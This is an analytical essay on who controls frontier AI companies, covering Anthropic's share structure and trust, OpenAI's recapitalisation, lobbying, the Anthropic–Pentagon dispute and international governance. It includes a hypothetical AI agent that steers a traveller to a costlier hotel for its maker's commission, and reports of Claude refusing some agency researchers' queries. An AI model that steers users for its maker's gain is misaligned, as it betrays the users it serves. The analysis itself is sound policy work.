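Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic has five classes of share, and the public can buy only Class A. As Lichtenberg explains, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters but no right to any profit. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

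The founders also own ordinary stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that each has 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings, which brings the seven founders' combined vote to about 61%. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, counting options and other shares not yet issued. On these votes, the seven therefore have slightly more power than the founder in the example, but none of them holds it alone.

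Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. At the listing, the four serving trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees choose their own successors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that they have no authority over daily management or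 strategy. A trustee who objected to how Claude behaved would have to persuade the directors to act, or persuade fellow trustees to replace those directors.

Commentators dispute how firmly the trust holds this power. When Anthropic set it up, trustees could elect one director in five, with more to follow, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the listing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The listing documents disclosed more of the terms, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concludes from them that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a class of share that lets them vote on certain limited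 matters. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while employees do not side with them.

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it completed a recapitalisation, which reorganised the ownership stakes in the business. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares, worth some $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Microsoft received about 27%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

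Microsoft's larger stake does not give it control. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, through special rights that do not depend on how many shares it owns. The campaign group Not For Private Gain notes in its *November update* that the Foundation shares with others the power to remove them. The Foundation's board has eight members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. When the recapitalisation closed, nearly all of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the people supervising the company were largely its own directors.

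### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Many large American companies have their legal home in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company must promote its value for shareholders, though courts give them a lot of freedom in deciding how. In 2010, however, a Delaware court struck down a measure that the directors of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had taken against eBay, a minority shareholder. The directors said it protected the site's community-minded culture, but the court did not accept this as a reason to override shareholders' financial interests.

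A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 charter instead referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", so the purpose that directors must weigh can change.

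Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must give each of the interests they balance. They fulfil their balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of personal interest, and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. A board deciding whether to delay a new model by three months for more safety tests, at a cost of $5 billion, could probably defend either choice. The PBC form protects directors who want to put safety first but does little to make others do so.

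Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though the company's mission might reduce their returns. Together, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. At OpenAI, which was unlisted at the time of the recapitalisation, 2% would have been worth about $10 billion. People harmed by an AI system may have claims under other laws, but they cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, because the directors do not owe that duty to the public.

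A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which had started as one in Nevada, had dropped the status in 2024.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more formal power in November 2023 than most boards have. The non-profit controlled the company outright, its directors answered to no shareholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chairman, and he resigned.

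Microsoft then offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had a financial reason to want Altman back, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without him. Late on 21 November the company announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on. A law firm later investigated for the new board and found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

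The directors gave way without being legally overruled, because the company they controlled would have been worth little without its staff, who could work elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues describe this dependence, but here it worked against the body with the public mission. Staff can stop a reckless chief executive or rescue a popular one, and their shareholdings may influence which they choose. If AI systems did most of the research, formal rights over the company and its computers would matter more.

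In a similar fight, Anthropic's trustees would have to act through directors against founders whom the staff know and have chosen to work for. A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* draws the lesson from OpenAI that the people given power by an AI company's documents may not hold it in practice. Anthropic has had no such public fight, so the trust's power in a crisis is untested.

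### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC that the non-profit would no longer control. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it money, sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge declined to halt the plan before trial. The plan also faced scrutiny from state attorneys general, who are mainly responsible in the United States for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated public purpose. OpenAI held talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. After those talks, it said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

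The two states let the recapitalisation go ahead in October 2025, on conditions. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a much stricter duty than the ordinary duty to balance interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but is not a board member. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

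These conditions did more to preserve the non-profit's control than its board had proposed. The two states could impose them because OpenAI had begun as a charity. They could not have demanded the same of Meta or SpaceX, which never held charitable assets, or of Anthropic, which was a for-profit company from the start. The conditions also leave the decisions to OpenAI's own committee. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, says that how OpenAI uses the structure may matter more than the legal outcome, and lists five signs to look for over the following year.

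### Whose interests does an AI agent serve?

AI companies' products increasingly make decisions for other people. An AI agent carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as booking a hotel or comparing insurance, within limits set by its maker. For example, OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks the company's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on the models, and ranks those businesses' instructions above users'. Some ranking is necessary, because otherwise any user could switch off the safeguards, but it also means that a user cannot order the agent to ignore its maker's commercial choices.

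Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent for a quiet hotel under €150. Hotel A costs €140 and pays the agent's maker a 15% commission, or €21. Hotel B is just as good, costs €125 and pays 5%, or €6.25. Recommending Hotel A would earn the maker an extra €14.75 and cost the traveller an extra €15. The agent would still have followed the instruction, and the traveller may never learn about Hotel B.

The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, warns in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that AI agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies. Colville (2026) sets out the argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. A few companies already own the phones, browsers, email and shops that an agent needs to use. He maps 29 products around Google's assistant and 18 around Microsoft's, and argues that many of them steer users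 towards the company's own services. A company in that position could install its agent by default, favour its own shops, charge merchants high commissions and sell advertisers a place in the agent's answers. It could also shape which news people see.

Switching costs would make this harder to escape, because an agent that has learned someone's habits and holds their passwords takes effort to replace. If the traveller makes two trips a year, poor recommendations cost €30, and few people would spend a weekend switching agents to save that much. Added up over a hundred million users, though, such losses would be a large sum for the company.

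Colville accepts that the danger is lower where users can easily change agents, so much depends on whether the market will stay competitive. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta gave a reason to think it might. He had found a year earlier that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than traditional search rivals had been for decades. He still barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant, so that it could not repeat in AI what it had done in search. His decision came before companies released the personal agents that Colville describes. It supports the view that new companies can challenge an old gatekeeper but may need a court's help.

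Platform owners can try to keep other companies' agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its agent, which shopped on Amazon's site for users. Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same access as the user. If platforms can refuse such access, the agent with the widest reach may be the one whose maker owns the most platforms, whether or not it serves users best.

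Colville's product map shows where companies have an opportunity to steer users, but not how often their agents do so. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said they would not influence the answers, and Anthropic said at about the same time that Claude would carry no ads. A user who sees one answer at a time cannot check such promises, but researchers could do so by sending an agent many matched requests in which only the commission or the owner of the product differs.

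### What holds the companies to their promises?

The companies offer several reasons to trust them. OpenAI argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's control makes its mission and commercial success advance together. Anthropic argues that founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote are free to turn money down, and it has warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Companies can also point out that their customers may leave after a scandal and have several similar models to choose from.

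Critics reply that this protects the founders' judgement, whatever that turns out to be. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) observes that shareholders with no voice must have faith that seven people will do the right thing for humanity, and the same is true of people who own no shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both name humanity as the beneficiary, but the public elects neither the OpenAI Foundation's directors nor Anthropic's trustees. Freeing founders from investors would make them more accountable to the public only if someone representing the public gained the power that investors lost. At OpenAI, the attorneys general partly fill that role. Anthropic has given it to trustees who choose one another, and TheZvi judges that they look like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

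Competition lets users leave a company that overcharges them or sells their attention, but it also puts a company at a disadvantage if it delays a model while its rivals release theirs. TheZvi takes Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary, unless he meant only that Anthropic would hold back individual models it considers unsafe.

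Suppliers also have leverage over AI companies, even without votes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that the large cloud companies gain from AI developers' dependence on their infrastructure. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, mostly without voting rights, and also sell it computing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it could pay that year's bills after a bad year. Paying the rest depends on many years of rapid growth, and a board that wanted to pause would have to renegotiate with suppliers that are also its competitors. One of them is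 SpaceX, which reported a contract to sell Anthropic compute for $1.25 billion a month (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026).

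## Do governments control AI companies, or depend on them?

Founders who can outvote their shareholders still have to deal with governments, which decide what their companies may export, where they may build and whether they can win public contracts. Governments also need the companies. Public money paid for much of the American work in nuclear physics, space flight and the early internet, but private money has paid for most of AI's development. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The private figure covers more than research, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but officials still cannot steer these companies by threatening to stop funding them.

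### What each side can use

| Who holds it | Lever | Recent example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Law | EU fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Companies can withhold products |
| State | Procurement | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Other customers bring in far more money |
| State | Export controls | US restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Lost sales, and distrust among foreign buyers |
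| State | Ownership | A US government stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, bought in 2025 | The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters |
| State | Compulsion | A proposal to force Anthropic to supply its models | Courts, and researchers who can resign |
| Company | Expertise | Laboratories know their models better than regulators do | Governments can hire experts and run their own tests |
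| Company | Infrastructure | US forces used Claude in operations against Iran | Rival suppliers |
| Company | Mobile investment | New data centres in the Gulf | Export licences for chips |
| Company | Political money | Campaign groups that AI executives fund | Voters who dislike AI |

A threat to withhold something has little force when the other side can get it elsewhere. The EU can threaten a company that wants to keep selling to hundreds of millions of Europeans, but a small country that relies on one foreign supplier has little to threaten that supplier with. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models during a dispute over tax or regulation. Even the EU has faced some of this pressure, as when Meta withheld some new models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable rules.

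### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each reported record spending on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, or $5.79 million together. The $7.5 million in its headline comes from a watchdog, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), and Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the three companies spent 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

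OpenAI and Anthropic are catching up with older companies in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (digi.no, citing the Financial Times). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

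These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic spent about one dollar in every 8,000 of revenue on lobbying in the third quarter, so the amount is a poor guide to its influence. The companies also do not all want the same thing. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) lists chip export controls and children's online safety among Anthropic's lobbying topics, and copyright and safety oversight among OpenAI's.

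Election spending is much larger. It flows mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of the year (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, has Amodei among its donors. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

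According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First spent over $63 million on the November 2026 midterms and ten of its 17 candidates won, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still undecided at the time. Leading the Future's higher win rate proves little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

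The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. OpenAI's staff then objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, dropped plans to give another $25 million. On election day, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

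Unpopular political spending can still stop a bill, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance and an opponent needs only 41 senators. Leading the Future had also kept $34 million unspent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A politician may respond to the possibility of a hostile campaign that never takes place, and spending records cannot show that influence.

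Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times what both AI networks spent. He owns rocket, car and social media businesses as well as xAI, so we can't attribute the money to AI policy. But it shows that one owner of a frontier laboratory can far outspend the groups that exist to influence AI law.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026 the US military was using Claude in classified systems, and Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department (the renamed Department of Defense) to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days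 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from court documents.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides were mainly arguing about who would decide disputed cases. For example, Anthropic might consider a drone autonomous if it chooses its own target under a commander's general order, while the Pentagon might not.

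Days before the break, Hegseth proposed invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private production, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Instead, on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Hegseth's ban covered even business unrelated to the military. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. His department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

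Hegseth had used two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
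| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation void | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the entire justification rested on a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, which the government later abandoned. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) lists her three grounds as unlawful retaliation for protected speech, denial of notice and a hearing, and action beyond what the law allowed. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she thought the threat to commandeer Claude was hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage it.

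The D.C. Circuit had already refused Anthropic temporary relief in April. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supplies in wartime. In September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company meant well but held that the 2018 law covers anyone whose actions might limit how a product works. Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, it could restrict what the military can do without needing secret access.

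The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The majority's reasoning would let the department exclude almost any AI supplier, because any model might refuse a request and every developer trains its model's next version. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

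Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would rehear it, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two prohibitions at issue in February.

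The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the wider measures, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. The Pentagon contract was worth little more than 1% of one quarter's revenue, so losing it was unlikely to change the company's mind, but the ban on dealing with contractors was a more serious threat.

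The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. After the talks collapsed, US forces used Claude to support operations in Iran. In June the administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, then lifted them within weeks after the two sides agreed on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

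Voters have no way to remove Amodei, as they could a president. If Anthropic may decide which lawful operations can use its software, so may companies with very different values. Musk refused in 2022 to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and people who approve of Anthropic's limits may not approve of his. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes a critical military role and then keeps control over lawful uses. Officers also worry that people could die if software refuses an instruction during a battle.

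Defenders of the refusal reply that an elected government still needs limits between elections. The government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and legislatures have been slow to write rules for AI. If software replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, its makers may be among the few people left who can. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Henderson pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and risking the label.

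The case against an unelected veto is strongest when a supplier has no competitors or could disable its product without warning. Anthropic had competitors and had stated its terms in advance. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. This made Anthropic's refusal less of a threat to the elected government, but also less of a check on it, because one company can't prevent a use that another will supply. Judge Lin and Thayer agree that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. If it can also punish a company for refusing, other suppliers have a reason not to refuse, which would weaken the check more than the loss of one contract would.

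### Voluntary promises, binding law and party direction

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which they promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. At the time, the administration was calling Anthropic a security risk. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". The vice president presented it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

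CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has appointed an auditor. But each company hires its own auditor, and at Meta, Zuckerberg's votes elect the directors who judge compliance.

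Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can act without the companies' agreement. It can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a maker to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has to be willing to use these powers against companies whose computing and models Europe needs. The Act also exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute over Claude.

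In China the state has more ways to direct companies and fewer independent courts to restrain it. Providers of public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A state-backed investor's 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary lets it appoint one of the three directors. Segal describes a policy of "military-civil fusion", which moves civilian technology to the armed forces. He acknowledges that companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command and considers the stability of this relationship an advantage.

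That stability partly reflects what happens to people who object. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion, a world record at the time. Regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the decision was not necessarily revenge. But Ma withdrew from public life for months, whereas Anthropic sued its government and then completed the largest listing in history.

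The Chinese state can give orders to its companies, but it still depends on their engineers and on foreign suppliers for results. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips after the authorities encouraged it to, but had run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

### Coalitions: who can leave, and who can veto?

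Chipmakers and cloud companies own parts of the AI laboratories that buy from them, and a laboratory can also gain a stake in its supplier. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire about a tenth of AMD's shares in stages as OpenAI installs AMD's chips.

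These arrangements can make demand look more independent than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $8 billion of sales and owns a stake in a laboratory that looks better equipped. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

The chipmaker can end the relationship more easily than the laboratory can, as long as other buyers are waiting for its chips. If its shares in the laboratory carry few votes, it can't formally veto the laboratory's decisions, but it can decide who gets scarce chips first. Anthropic reduces this risk by buying from several competing suppliers, so no single one can easily constrain it, although they might all favour faster growth over a pause.

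Gulf state funds have also invested in AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In a 2025 memo published by WIRED, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted to staff that taking such money would enrich authoritarian rulers and that the hope of more might give them some soft power over the company. A fund with a small stake can't outvote the founders, but it can decline to invest in the next funding round, and its refusal matters most when the company is short of cash.

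The US government can veto much of this, because the Gulf's data centres need American chips. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. But once a data centre is built in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates control the land, electricity and police, while Washington can only withhold new chips and support. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares relying on foreign AI to flying from another country's aircraft carriers, which that country may take back. The paper proposes measuring sovereignty as the share of a nation's computing that comes from its own sources, so a country with a quarter of its capacity at home would score 0.25. This score would be misleading if foreigners ran that quarter or supplied its chips.

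Governments have formed alliances around the same supply chain. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, with partners including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Any member can leave, and the strongest powers to block supply come from national export controls rather than the declaration. The United States can block many foreign chip sales because its export rules cover products made with American technology. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands licenses exports of these machines and, under American pressure, has kept them from China since 2019. China, which is not a member of Pax Silica, can also restrict supply. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after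 a deal with Trump.

AI companies may also form a coalition of their own. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information. Sharing details of a cyberattack could protect everyone, but companies might also use the exchanges to agree on prices or shut out a newcomer. Any exemption would need to be narrow, and a regulator would need to be able to see what the companies shared.

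### Should there be one AI project?

Some people would go further and put frontier development in a single organisation. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body to develop advanced AI, with its member states banning such work everywhere else.

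The first argument for merging American AI companies into one project is that they would no longer race each other. Suppose three American companies are a month apart and the best Chinese company is nine months behind the leader. The leader can spend only about a month on extra safety tests before an American rival passes it, but a merged project could spend nearly nine before the Chinese company does. A merged project could also keep dangerous models in fewer places and apply one policy on who may use them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a government chain of command, despite its faults, would be safer than private executives in charge of superintelligence.

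Foreign rivals might act before the nine months are over. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project would alarm China and could provoke sabotage. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they do not address whether governments could agree on the ban their plan needs.

Others object that a single project would remove the organisations best able to check it. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company with other customers, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI because a rival existed. If one state project made every frontier model, researchers who objected would have no comparable employer to join, outsiders would have no equally capable system to test its claims against, and anyone who captured the project would face no comparable rival.

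Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these points in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively oppose centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power. They concede that it would reduce racing between Western companies, but are unsure whether it would speed up or slow down the race with China, or whether one project would secure its models better than several. Having more projects also gives thieves more targets and makes it more likely that at least one project is run recklessly. As a compromise, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested a network of publicly funded laboratories in several countries, so that they would not all fail if one did.

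An international project could also divide control through its voting rules. Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Western governments founded in 1964, gave the United States about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's share plus 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5%. The United States could block these decisions but needed partners to pass them, and the other members could also block them if enough voted together. The same rule could stop one government from directing an AI project alone, but only if the country hosting the data centres obeyed votes it lost.

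## Who receives the gains from AI?

Voting rules determine who directs an AI company or project, but the money it saves or earns may go to other people. Who gets that money depends heavily on which firms have competitors.

### How a saving of 80 gets divided

Suppose an insurer pays its claims staff 100 units a year in wages. An AI system could do the same work for 20, which covers the supplier's costs for electricity, chips and employees, plus an ordinary return for its investors. Replacing the claims staff would therefore save 80 units a year.

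If there are many insurers and many AI suppliers, the suppliers undercut one another until the system sells for about 20. All the insurers buy it, then undercut one another until premiums fall by 80. Customers receive the whole saving, although the first insurer to automate may keep most of it until its rivals catch up.

An insurer with few rivals does not need to cut premiums. Suppose its remaining staff, who now supervise the system, negotiate pay rises worth 10. If the state taxes the other 70 at 20%, it collects 14 and the owners keep 56.

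The result changes again if insurers compete but only one company sells the system. An insurer will buy at any price below the 100 it pays in wages, so the supplier can charge 95. Insurers save 5, which competition forces them to pass on to customers, and the supplier collects 75 more than its costs. If the supplier depends on a single chipmaker, the chipmaker can raise its prices and take, say, 45 of that 75.

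| Who gains | Competition everywhere | Insurer with few rivals | Single AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Insurer's owners | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Insurer's remaining staff | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| AI supplier's owners | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Chipmaker's owners | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| State, from profit tax | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 80 |

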